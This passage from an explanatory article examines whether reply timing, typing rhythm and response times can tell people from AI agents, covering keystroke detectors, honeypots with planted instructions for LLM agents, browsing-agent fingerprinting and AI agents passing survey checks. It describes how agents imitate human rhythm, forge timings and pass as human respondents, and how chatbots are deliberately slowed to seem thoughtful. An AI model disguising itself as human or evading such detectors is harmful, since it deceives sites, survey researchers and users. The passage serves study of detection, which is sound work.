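where *E* is the number of characters in the message a participant received and *R* the number in the reply. A 30-character reply to a 40-character message would take about 25 seconds.

Message length explained only 40% of the variation in reply time. Even after Jacquet and colleagues subtracted the expected time, ordinary replies had a standard deviation of about 17 seconds. Reply time also depended on the content of the message, with participants taking almost nine seconds longer when the student had ignored what they had just said.

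To use the advice properly, a reader would therefore have to record the length of each message and reply, when each arrived to the second, and roughly how hard the message was to answer. Many messaging apps show only the minute. The reader would also need the same measurements from real people on the same channel, because a spread in reply times that looks suspiciously small in casual chat may be normal at a help desk.

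A handful of replies is too few to show how much a sender's reply times vary. Suppose the times of five replies, adjusted for length, have a standard deviation of six seconds. If reply times follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the sender's true standard deviation runs from 3.6 to about 17 seconds, so the sender could be quite regular or as variable as the people in Jacquet and colleagues' experiment. With fifty replies and the same standard deviation, the interval narrows to between 5 and 7.5 seconds. Real reply times are occasionally very long, which makes small samples even less reliable.

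Checking whether a correspondent slows down for difficult messages takes even longer. If reply times vary as much as Jacquet and colleagues found, a reader would need about 90 replies to difficult messages and 90 to easy ones for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-second difference. Their participants sent about a dozen messages per conversation. One person's reply times probably vary less than a group's, so the number needed may be lower, but it is unlikely to be as low as five.

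An exactly constant delay would be easier to spot. If a two-word answer and a 300-character paragraph both arrived after 2.3 seconds, people could notice the pattern without statistics, although the speed of the paragraph alone would already point to a program.

### Slowing a system on purpose

Companies have deliberately slowed their chatbots. Lufthansa slowed its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about its instant replies, according to Gnewuch and colleagues. Tan told WSN that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues borrow the term "performative deliberation" for pauses that simulate mental effort, and point out that users can't check how long the computing took.

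*Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. The experiment supports this only in part, since participants found the slower answers more thoughtful but didn't report trusting them more. Slowing every answer could also make people use a company's product less, since slower answers on compar:IA drew fewer follow-up questions. A company might be more tempted to take a stored answer, which costs almost nothing to serve, and display it word by word as if the model were writing it. The French votes suggest that this could make the answer seem better.

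Tan and colleagues argue that delays from real computation need little justification, but that designers who use timing to influence people should tell them so or let them control the timing. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested the effect of explaining a chatbot's timing in *Explaining the Wait*. They showed 194 people recordings of a chatbot answering questions about astronomy, either instantly or after a delay that depended on the answer. In some recordings, a sentence explained that the chatbot was searching its knowledge base (for instant answers) or generating a reply with its latest AI model (for delayed ones). The explanation made the instant chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy but had no effect for the delayed one.

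Zhang and colleagues prepared all the answers in advance, and they acknowledge that explanations for a wait needn't describe how a system really works. An explanation can therefore raise trust without being true, so telling users why they are waiting protects them only if the stated reason is true.

The form of the message also affects how people experience a wait. *Counting the Wait* (2026) tested 425 people by interrupting a visual reasoning task with a forced wait. A countdown of the time remaining frustrated people more than a display of the time elapsed, but the wait felt longer with no display than with the countdown. Neither display changed how well people did when they resumed the task. A company could use such findings to make an honest delay easier to bear, but an operator who adds a pause to make a program pass for a person can't explain the pause without revealing that it's a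 program.

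## Can typing rhythm separate a person from a program?

Typing produces timing evidence much faster than exchanging messages does. Someone who types a 600-character answer into a web form presses at least 600 keys, and the page can time each one. Keystroke dynamics, the measurement of this rhythm, began as a way to recognise individual typists. Researchers now also use it to tell people from programs, and people composing text from people copying it.

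### What a page can measure

The two basic measurements are how long the typist holds a key down and how long they take to reach the next one. For the second, researchers use either the inter-keystroke interval or "flight time". Flight time usually runs from the release of one key to the press of the next, so it is negative when the typist presses a key before releasing the previous one. A web page can also record longer pauses, deletions and pastes, which fill the text box without a key press for each character.

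The study of 136 million keystrokes by Dhakal and colleagues gives human norms for most of these.

| Average | Fastest tenth | All typists | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from press to press | 122 ms | 239 ms | 481 ms |
| Time each key stays down | 104 ms | 116 ms | 129 ms |
| Share of presses that delete something | 3.4% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Share of presses made before releasing the last key | 50% | 25% | 8% |

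The slowest typists take four times as long between keys as the fastest, but they hold each key for nearly the same time. A half-second gap between keys is therefore unremarkable, but a key released after 10 milliseconds would be strange at any skill level. Fast typists also press the next key before releasing the last one about half the time, so a program that types very fast but always releases each key first doesn't resemble them.

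The norms depend on the device. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) reports an average of 36 words a minute on phones, against 52 in the keyboard study, and about twice as many uncorrected errors (2.3% against 1.2%). Both sets of norms come from people copying text, and people type differently when they compose their own.

### Composing and copy-typing

Someone composing a sentence often decides what to say and how to say it while typing, and tends to pause at those decisions. A tenant might quickly type "the landlord should pay because", stop for three seconds to think of the reason, then go back and change "should" to "must". Someone copying the finished sentence only has to read it and press the keys, so they need neither the pause nor the change.

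Conijn and colleagues used this difference to tell copied texts from freely written emails with 78% accuracy, according to *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024). People writing freely paused longer before words and more briefly within them. Crossley and colleagues later reached 99% with argumentative essays. They collected essays from 4,992 online workers before ChatGPT came out, picked 500 of the better ones and had workers copy them. The original writers paused more often before words and sentences and revised more, while the copyists typed straight through.

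The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Conijn and colleagues used short texts, around 650 characters long, from only 36 people. Crossley and colleagues compared one group of writers with a separate group of copyists, so their detector may have partly picked up differences between the people in the two groups.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) proposes a measure of whether typists slow down for harder content. It is the rank correlation between the difficulty of each piece of text (for instance, how unpredictable it is) and the pause before the typist begins it. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, puts the correlation at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The measure compares each typist's pauses with one another, so a slow typist need not look suspicious.

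However, the composing and copying figures come from different datasets. Some of the copying data come from Dhakal and colleagues, whose volunteers were told to memorise each short sentence before typing it. That isn't much like copying a whole essay, and some of the difference in correlation may come from the people and tasks. Condrey recommends a study in which the same people both compose and copy.

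### Crude scripts and browsing agents

These studies compare two things that people do. How a program enters its text determines whether typing rhythm exposes it, and some programs are very easy to detect this way.

*A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (Aghaei Nia, 2025) added a typing check to a CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A language model wrote simple questions, such as the capital of France, and the page checked both the answer and how the visitor typed it. It rejected pasted answers and typing in which the intervals between keystrokes had a standard deviation below 20 milliseconds. Fifteen volunteers made 45 attempts and passed 87% of them on the first try. They passed the rest on the second try, mostly after typing errors.

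The test caught both bots in all 50 trials of each, but one pasted the answer and the other pressed a key exactly every 50 milliseconds. No person types that evenly, and 50 milliseconds is shorter than the shortest typical interval in Dhakal and colleagues' data, about 60 milliseconds. Aghaei Nia acknowledges that these bots were simplistic. The short answers are another weakness. One sample question asks for 3 plus 5, and typing "8" produces no interval to measure.

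*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students with seven AI agents that operate a web browser for their users. All of them booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post on websites built for the study. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude normally filled the text box without pressing any keys. When it was told to type for the forum task, it held each key for less than a millisecond and waited less than a millisecond before pressing the next.

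The other three agents typed by default, though Skyvern used key presses only for the last 20 characters of a long text. Manus held each key for 53 milliseconds and waited 1.4 milliseconds before pressing the next, so its key presses started about 54 milliseconds apart. Skyvern's started about 21 milliseconds apart and Browser Use's about 15. A simple speed limit would therefore have caught every agent that typed. The pasting agents are harder to judge by typing alone, because people paste too.

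Wang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score above 99.9%, but the agents weren't trying to look human. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets that the detector finds. The classifier also used scrolling and pointer movement, so the score doesn't reflect typing alone. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between 63% and 80%. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers this score, so it doesn't show how many people the classifier would have misjudged.

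*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that records how a document is written and uses typing rhythm and editing to detect agents. In a test, an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote discussion posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters in the platform's editor, and some of the prompts asked for human-like behaviour. The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and flagged none of 17 people. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same activity logs but no examples to learn from, caught 18 agent sessions and wrongly flagged one person.

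This result is encouraging for the detector, but 17 people are too few to establish that its false positive rate is low. Even if the true rate were 16%, a test on 17 people would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false positives.

### How many key presses are enough?

The more closely a program's typing resembles a person's, the more typing a detector needs to tell them apart. As with reply times, the weight of each interval between keystrokes as evidence is the ratio of its probabilities for a person and for a program. If the intervals are independent, these ratios multiply and their natural logarithms add, giving a total in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so evidence of 1,000 to 1 takes 6.9 nats.

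Suppose that the logarithms of inter-keystroke intervals are independent and follow a bell curve, with the same mean for the person and the program. The person's standard deviation is σ_H and the program's is σ_P. When the program is typing, each interval gives on average

ln(σ_H / σ_P) + σ_P² / (2σ_H²) − 1/2

nats of evidence that it is a program. The table takes σ_H as 0.5 and a median interval of 200 milliseconds. These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real person or agent.

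| σ_P | Middle two-thirds of the program's intervals | Evidence per key | Keys for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 156 to 257 ms | 0.32 nats | about 22 |
| 0.45 | 128 to 314 ms | 0.01 nats | about 670 |
| 0.5 (same as the person) | 121 to 330 ms | None | No number is enough |

A program whose typing rhythm is half as variable as a person's can be identified after 22 keys, or about four words. One that is 90% as variable takes about 30 times as much typing, or about 670 keys and 130 words. These are averages, and close to half of all programs would still fall short of 1,000 to 1 after those numbers of keys.

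By the same calculation, a one-word answer reveals little. Typing "Paris" produces four intervals between keystrokes, which give about 1.3 nats of evidence, or odds of 3.6 to 1, even against the less variable program.

A detector needs to see more typing when agents are rare. On a site with 100 agents and 10,000 people, if a visitor's typing is 1,000 times more likely to come from an agent than from a person, the odds that the visitor is an agent are still only 10 to 1. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1, the detector would need about 36 keystrokes in the first case and 1,100 in the second.

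*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) measured the effect of sample size on a related problem, detecting malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands. The study compared 18,816 human typing sessions with synthetic versions of the same texts, using only hold and flight times. Detection improved quickly from 10 to 70 key presses and mostly levelled off by 100. Longer samples helped only slightly, mainly against the most difficult imitations, roughly as the calculation would suggest.

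Real intervals aren't independent, however. A typist who is tired or typing an awkward word may be slow for several keys in a row, so those keys provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. But the order of fast and slow intervals is also evidence, because a program could match the overall human spread and still pause in the wrong places. "No number is enough" therefore strictly applies only when the program matches the whole pattern.

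In an asynchronous exchange, a 670-character email contains enough typing for the harder case in the table, but its recipient sees only one reply time. If reply times followed the same model and the correspondent sent ten replies a day, collecting 22 observations would take just over two days, and collecting 670 would take 67 days. These estimates are optimistic because reply times depend on much more than the sender's writing.

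### Imitated rhythm and borrowed words

A program can imitate human typing rhythm. Lotto and colleagues point out that this is easier than impersonating a particular user, because any rhythm the detector accepts as human will do. Their detectors were nearly perfect against the kinds of imitation they had trained on, but often much worse against unfamiliar kinds. Their most broadly trained detector had an AUC above 0.9 against nine of twelve kinds of imitation, but only about 0.71 against two others. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random synthetic sample as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. More sophisticated imitations weren't consistently harder to detect.

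Condrey reports an earlier study in which forged timings got past five rhythm-based classifiers at least 99.8% of the time. Condrey argues that pauses tied to the content are harder to forge, because they have to fall in the right places for the text. To test this, Condrey used the typing records of 4,971 people from *The KLiCKe corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025), a public collection of argumentative writing by adults in the United States. A classifier using seven typing measures had an AUC of 0.83 against four kinds of faked session, from pasting to expert forgery. Given one real and one faked session, it would rate the faked one as more likely to be real about one time in six.

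Condrey estimates that a person would need 30 to 60 minutes to prepare a convincing performance of a 1,500-word text, about as long as writing the text might take. Nobody has tested that estimate, and the time a program would need could be very different.

If a person copy-types a chatbot's answer, the typing rhythm is human, so the answer should pass a check for programs without any imitation. Only a detector that distinguishes composing from copying might catch this, and rewording the answer makes detection harder.

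In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied 34 students who typed out answers from ChatGPT and another 90 who put AI answers into their own words. They compared this typing with the students' typing when they wrote answers unaided. They also used older typing records from 353 people that involved no AI text. Most of their detectors combined key timings with details of the writing, such as spelling mistakes and nouns per sentence, in stretches of 1,000 key presses.

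The detectors' best F1 scores were 97% to 99%, when the training data came from the same typist or type of keyboard as the test data. The keyboard comparison used the older records, in which the copied text was a speech by Steve Jobs. On reworded AI answers, the same detectors scored only about 76%, while a neural network called TypeNet reached 87%. If a test has equal numbers of honest and assisted samples, and a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often, an F1 of 87% means it wrongly flags 13% of the honest samples. The students did the unaided session first, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference between sessions.

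Bucknell University, where one of the researchers works, says typing patterns are hard to replicate by copying, transcribing or paraphrasing. That seems optimistic given the scores for reworded text. Forged rhythms also considerably weakened several of the detectors. Mehta and colleagues made the detectors more robust by including forgeries in the training data, but they expect that more adaptive forgeries could be a stronger threat.

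A less ambitious approach looks only for large blocks of text that arrive at once. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) combined 1,447 real sessions in which people wrote with optional AI suggestions with 400 simulated ones in which a writer pasted nearly the whole document and then edited it lightly. Their classifier caught almost all the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for wholesale pasting. Davalos and Zhang designed the simulated behaviour themselves, so these figures may not hold for real students.

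The classifier was much worse at telling people who used AI suggestions freely from people who used few or none, with an F1 of 61% for the second group. Davalos and Zhang see this as an advantage, since many courses allow some AI help. But it also means the method would miss a writer who built a whole essay by accepting suggestions a phrase at a time. Writers in these sessions kept 93% of the characters the AI contributed. The method would also miss someone who copy-typed a whole essay at a natural pace.

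### Privacy and disability

Typing records can reveal who is typing as well as whether the typist is a person. Mehta and colleagues cite a finding that about 100 key presses can be enough to identify someone in a database of 1,000. A site that checks for programs could therefore also recognise individual visitors. If it logs which keys they press, it also records what they write, including words they delete before sending.

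Lotto and colleagues' detector receives only the timings, and they suggest that the user's computer calculate these and discard the key names immediately. Condrey proposes rounding intervals down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds, which hardly affects a two-second pause but blurs the finer details of a person's rhythm. This probably protects privacy only weakly, because in a study Condrey cites, timing keys with a coarser 15-millisecond clock raised the error rate for verifying identity by only 4.2%. Condrey projected how well rounding would protect privacy but did not measure it.

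People may object to the recording even when it could help prove they wrote something. In Zhu and colleagues' survey of 90 Humanly users, those who read the platform's evidence rated it 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust. The writers gave a lower average of 3.73 on questions that included how anxious the recording made them, and some were uneasy about such detailed logs. Condrey notes that students expect teachers to judge their words and not their pauses, and recommends that students be free to refuse without losing marks and have an alternative such as an oral defence.

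People who don't type in the usual way face the highest risk of a false accusation. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence without a key press, which looks much like a paste. The timing of input from eye-gaze keyboards and switches partly reflects the device. People with motor impairments may have long, irregular intervals between keys, and people using screen readers may pause to listen. People writing in a second language may also pause more to find words, even when copying. Lotto and colleagues acknowledge that their human data don't cover every accessibility tool, and Condrey's essay writers were mostly university-educated adults at desktop keyboards.

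An average false positive rate can hide a detector's failure on a particular group of people. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 human visitors dictate their messages, and a detector flags all of them and nobody else. Its false positive rate is 1%, which would look good in a published test, but it has shut out everyone who dictates. Trying again wouldn't help them, because the detector would make the same mistake each time.

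Condrey cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that, in large-scale writing assessments, keystroke detectors showed negligible differences in how they treated demographic groups, apart from a small one by gender. This doesn't establish that the detectors treat users of assistive technology fairly. Davalos and Zhang want institutions to measure false positives separately for different groups before using such a system. They also want institutions to tell students in advance what it records, show them the same timeline their teacher sees, and treat a flag as grounds for a conversation but never as proof of cheating.

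Condrey suggests comparing disabled people's typing with their own earlier typing instead of the population average. That could work in a course that lasts a term, but a website has no earlier typing from a first-time visitor. People who dictate would need a check that doesn't involve typing.

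## Can response times expose an AI agent?

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) proposes a timing check that requires no typing. The candidate only has to say whether a string of letters is a word. People do this faster when a related word has come just before, an effect psychologists call priming. For example, they recognise "butter" sooner after "bread" than after "dog" or a made-up word.

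The day before the test, French's interrogator gives a list of words and non-words to people from the same culture as the human candidate and records their average recognition times. During the test, she gives both candidates the same list and picks as the human the one whose times are closer to the averages.

French, a psychologist, wrote that a machine would "invariably fail". To respond faster to the right words, it would need to know how strongly each concept brings every other one to mind, and he thought that only human experience could supply that knowledge. For example, someone who has baked cakes links breaking the eggs to mixing them with flour, and the mixing to the oven, in that order. A programmer could enter these concepts by hand, but would also have to set the strength of every link between them, then do the same for every other sequence of events that people know. French thought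 this might be possible in theory but found it very implausible.

He objected that Turing's test detects only human intelligence, so a clever machine that had never lived a human life would fail it. That is a drawback in a test of intelligence, but it is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a person is answering.

### Learning the associations from text

French expected critics to object that recognition speed has nothing to do with intelligence, so he also offered questions that don't require timing. One was how good "Flugly" would be as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. He argued that a machine would fail these too, because the answers also depend on associations that people pick up over a lifetime.

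Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a program could find the associations in text. Turney's program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. For "Flugly", it looked for names beginning with "Flu" near "bear", "accountant" and "actress". On a scale of 1 to 10, it rated the name 10 for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 1 for an actress, the order French had suggested. Turney fixed the method in advance and allowed only one try per question. However, the order of the last two is unreliable because it rests on four pages for the accountant and one for the actress.

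The same approach had also scored 74% on 80 synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. College applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

These results concern ratings and synonyms, but they also weaken the case for the speed test, because French gave the same reason for both kinds of test. If a program can learn human associations from text, it can also estimate which words a person would recognise sooner.

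Language models learn associations from far more text than Turney's program could search. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. People generally take longer to read improbable words, so reading researchers use these probabilities to predict how long people spend on a word. The predictions are imperfect, and larger models don't always make better ones. Reading a sentence also differs from recognising isolated words, so these findings don't show that a current model would pass French's test, though they make it hard to argue that a machine must fail.

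French's rule for picking the human could also fail because no individual responds exactly like the average of a group. A program that estimated the averages well could come closer to them than the real person does, and the interrogator would then pick the program.

She would also need many measurements. If a related word sped up recognition by 40 milliseconds, for example, and recognition times otherwise had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, she would need about 100 related words and 100 unrelated ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She could do this with a web page that times key presses, but not from the arrival times of chat messages alone, because small variations in network delay would hide the difference.

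The test might still catch a program whose operator hasn't tried to make it pass, because such a program would probably not respond to "butter" any faster after "bread".

### Intruders and decoys

A cruder test checks only whether replies come too fast for a person. Reworr and Volkov used this test in late 2024 to look for AI agents among hackers (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2025). They set up honeypots, decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what intruders do.

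An intruder on the server could be a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent. To rule out scripts, Reworr and Volkov placed instructions in the server's text that a language model might follow but a simple script would not understand. A person might follow them too, so the researchers used response times to rule out people. In preliminary trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type a response.

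Speed alone would not have identified agents, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server were just as fast. Out of 8,130,731 attempts over about three months, Reworr and Volkov found eight possible agents. One followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which passed both tests. Another followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent. Nobody could check who was behind any of the eight, so the study doesn't show how accurate the time limit was.

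The limit is also outdated, because it came from agents built on a single model that answered without long reasoning. Very fast replies still point to a machine, but some current models reason for much longer, and an agent that takes ten seconds before each command now looks like that second intruder.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which a language model runs the decoy and AI agents attack it. The model had to imitate one of 16 web applications, and the agents could report that they had found a decoy and leave. Median reply times for the five models in the main test ranged from 3.3 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash to 13.7 seconds for the slowest model.

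These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7 seconds because they measure the decoy's replies, not the intruder's. Gemini 3 Flash also generated over 200 tokens per reply on average, far more than an intruder needs for a short command. A language model's response time therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

The attacking agents repeatedly cited slow replies and timeouts as evidence of a decoy, which makes sense because three seconds, though quick for a person, is slow for a web server. But slowness doesn't seem to have exposed the decoys, since Vero and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's speed and how often the agents detected it.

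In a further test, they tried to make the decoys faster:

| Decoy | Delay | Detected by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 seconds | 38% |
| DiffusionGemma, a faster model | 0.6 seconds | 50% |
| DiffusionGemma, reusing stored replies | 0.2 seconds | 79% |
| An existing decoy that follows fixed rules | Almost none | 97% |

The faster decoys did worse, probably because their replies were less accurate. Agents in the study commonly cited responses that contradicted the application's specification or the agents' own earlier requests. The agent in this further test also tended to mistake real applications for decoys, so the percentages overstate its ability to tell them apart. Like the judges in the Turing tests, the agents cited slowness as a reason, but there was no evidence that it was a reliable one.

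### What timing adds to other traces

Websites can collect more than response times. A visitor's browser reveals details about itself when it sets up an encrypted connection and in the headers it sends with each request. A script on the page can also read the screen size and fonts, and record how the visitor scrolls, clicks and types.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, measured how useful each kind of evidence is. They sent six AI agents through a seven-page site, 30 times each, and asked 30 people to do the same. They also ran three traditional crawlers, programs that download pages by following links.

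Claude worked quickly and at a steady pace, while Gemini was steady but slow. ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 visits took around 700 seconds. A single time limit would therefore affect these agents very differently.

Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the ten kinds of visitor produced each session. The last column gives its F1 score for people.

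| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of page requests | 86% | 54% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 77% | 97% |
| Request headers | 82% | 95% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% (no crawlers) | 100% |
| Everything combined | 100% (no crawlers) | 100% |

Timing alone gave an accuracy of 86%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. It was best at recognising crawlers and worst at recognising people. Without the crawlers, its average F1 falls from 85% to 79%. Timing was also of little use early in a visit, when its average F1 was around 30% over the first 30 requests. A site that wants to stop an agent before it has read much can't wait for a better estimate. Combining all the evidence gave an F1 above 60% after three requests.

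Adding the timing of requests to the behaviour data made no measurable difference, because the behaviour data alone already gave perfect results. But that data included other timings, such as how long visitors held keys down, how long they stayed on each page and the gaps between their actions. Kang and colleagues didn't test the behaviour data without these timings, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

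The perfect scores need some caution because 30 people, like the 17 in the Humanly test, are too few to establish a low false positive rate. To protect their privacy, all the participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the high scores for people in the two network rows may partly reflect how recognisable that laptop was.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguished people, AI agents and older automation tools without using timing. It combined the visitor's network address, the set-up of the encrypted connection and details of the browser, all of which a site can collect in a single visit. It identified the type of visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. The browser details alone gave 93%, and the network address and connection set-up together gave 81%.

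Agents running on company servers were the easiest to identify. Those running on a user's own computer shared its network address and often its connection set-up, so only the browser details could reliably expose them. Several agents offered a "stealth" mode, which often made them easier to detect because it introduced inconsistencies. The human data came from just two computers belonging to the researchers, so the study provides little evidence of how many ordinary visitors such a detector would wrongly flag.

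Browser details gave an F1 of only 82% in Wang and colleagues' experiment with seven agents, well below the score for behaviour, because three of the agents left identical traces when they ran on the same computer. The agents' scrolling was more distinctive, since they all scrolled in jumps. When Wang and colleagues also tried the site with bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web-security company, it blocked only one of the seven agents.

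Timing may be more useful for telling agents apart once a site knows that a visitor isn't human. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) found that timing was the main clue to which of 14 models was driving an agent, although it became less useful when the agent's pace changed. That fits the table, where timing identified most of the agents better than it identified people.

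Kang and colleagues expect that an agent's operator would find it easier to disguise the timing of requests than the encrypted connection, but they didn't test this. If they are right, request timing adds little for a site that already has good network and behaviour data, and that small benefit would be among the first to disappear if an operator tried to hide.

### AI in online surveys

Many researchers pay strangers on the internet to answer surveys. An agent that could pass for a human respondent would earn money for its operator and could distort the results. Survey companies therefore monitor how long respondents spend on each question, along with their clicks and mouse movements.

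A fast answer is weaker evidence of a machine in a survey than in a chat, because anyone can tick a box in a second without reading the question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how often researchers have mistaken careless or dishonest people for programs. One 2022 paper attributed about 97% of its responses to bots. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated respondents with a record of poor answers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. When these respondents were shown objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian name. Litman's team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English.

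That work dates from 2018 to 2023, before capable agents were widely available. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent, built by Westwood, that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch bots and people who aren't reading. The study included 43,800 evaluations of the agent's answers in total, some of which tested whether the answers were consistent with one another. One remaining weakness was that the agent named the capitals of US states correctly about 75% of the time, which Westwood considered unrealistically high for a typical person.

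Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. His results support that, but they don't show how often agents answer real surveys, and he acknowledged that nobody had measured this precisely.

Researchers looked directly for AI use in surveys with 250 respondents in total. The share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a platform for academic studies, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced that share but didn't necessarily improve the data. The respondents who used AI got help from a chatbot, and none had an agent operate the browser, so a detector that looked only for automated browser use could have passed all of them. The researchers recommended recording keystrokes to detect chatbot use.

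Finding no agents among 250 respondents doesn't mean there are none on these platforms. If 1% of respondents were agents, a sample of this size would include none about 8% of the time.

### Is it common because it is possible?

Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, told the Association for Psychological Science that "just because it's possible doesn't mean that it's common". Gordon makes the same objection in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, arguing that an agent would have to get past a platform's identity checks and build up a credible history over months, and that surveys pay too little to make this worthwhile. He also points out that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people. Gordon works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but his distinction between passing one survey and operating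 undetected on a platform is fair. Litman makes a similar point and has a similar commercial interest.

The objection limits what we can conclude from Westwood's experiment, but it doesn't show that agents are rare. A 2026 preprint by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, which the association summarises, comes closer to measuring how common they are. About 2% of verified humans failed its AI-detection tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

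We can turn such figures into a rough estimate. If a detector flags a share *r* of all respondents, catches a share *d* of agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of people, the share of agents is

*a* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the tests catch 95% of agents and wrongly flag 2% of humans, agents would make up about 4% of respondents on Prolific, 9% on CloudResearch and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

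These are probably overestimates. A person who pastes a question into a chatbot might fail the tests too. The calculation also assumes that ordinary paid respondents fail as rarely as the verified humans did. If carelessness alone made 6% of the people on Prolific fail, the estimate for Prolific would drop to zero. The dispute therefore depends largely on the false positive rate among ordinary respondents.

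### How often is a flag right?

The false positive rate matters even more when someone has to decide about an individual. Suppose 1% of a survey's 2,000 respondents are agents, and a detector catches 95% of agents but wrongly flags 2% of people. It would flag 19 of the 20 agents and about 40 of the 1,980 people. Only about a third of its flags would be right, even though it would catch nearly all the agents.

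In general, the share of flags that are right is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The table applies this to the same detector in a survey of 10,000 people and agents, including the estimates above for the three platforms.

| Share of agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 4% (Prolific estimate) | 380 | 192 | 66% |
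| 9% (CloudResearch estimate) | 855 | 182 | 82% |
| 41% (Mechanical Turk estimate) | 3,895 | 118 | 97% |

As agents become more common, a detector has more of them to find, but the number of people it wrongly flags hardly changes until agents are very common. A detector that is reliable enough for Mechanical Turk could therefore be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a platform where agents are rare.

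Catching more agents would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of respondents were agents and the detector caught all of them, its 2% false positive rate would still leave only 34% of its flags correct. For 90% of flags to be correct at its current 95% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Only a large test can show that a false positive rate is that low. Gordon reports that Prolific's own check made no mistakes on 125 people and 125 sessions by AI agents. But a check that wrongly flags 2% of people would still make no mistakes on 125 people about 8% of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that its rate is below 0.1%, a check would need to make no mistakes on around 3,000 people. Gordon also reports that CloudResearch caught every agent in its tests and correctly identified more than 99% of people. If its false positive rate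 were just below 1%, about half of its flags would be wrong on a platform where 1% of respondents were agents.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the 59 respondents flagged in the survey of 2,000 take another test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 18 of the 19 agents and, on average, fewer than one of the 40 people. But if both tests measure response time, a person who answers unusually quickly or steadily may fail both for the same reason, so the second flag would add little. A video interview like Litman's, or a question about something the respondent said earlier, is more likely to provide new evidence.

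How much certainty is needed depends on what happens to flagged respondents. A researcher who discards all 59 responses loses 2% of the human ones, which may be acceptable unless those people differ from the rest in ways that matter to the survey. A platform that closes the accounts would ban about 40 people along with the 19 agents. According to Gordon, respondents caught cheating forfeit their earnings and can also be blacklisted by other platforms.

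## How did CAPTCHAs come to rely on behaviour and timing?

Websites had to tell people from programs long before AI agents existed. The first CAPTCHAs used puzzles, such as reading a distorted word, and admitted anyone who solved them, regardless of timing. As programs learned to solve one kind of puzzle after another, CAPTCHA providers began to record how visitors behaved. They later stopped showing puzzles to visitors who seemed low-risk.

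### The original logic

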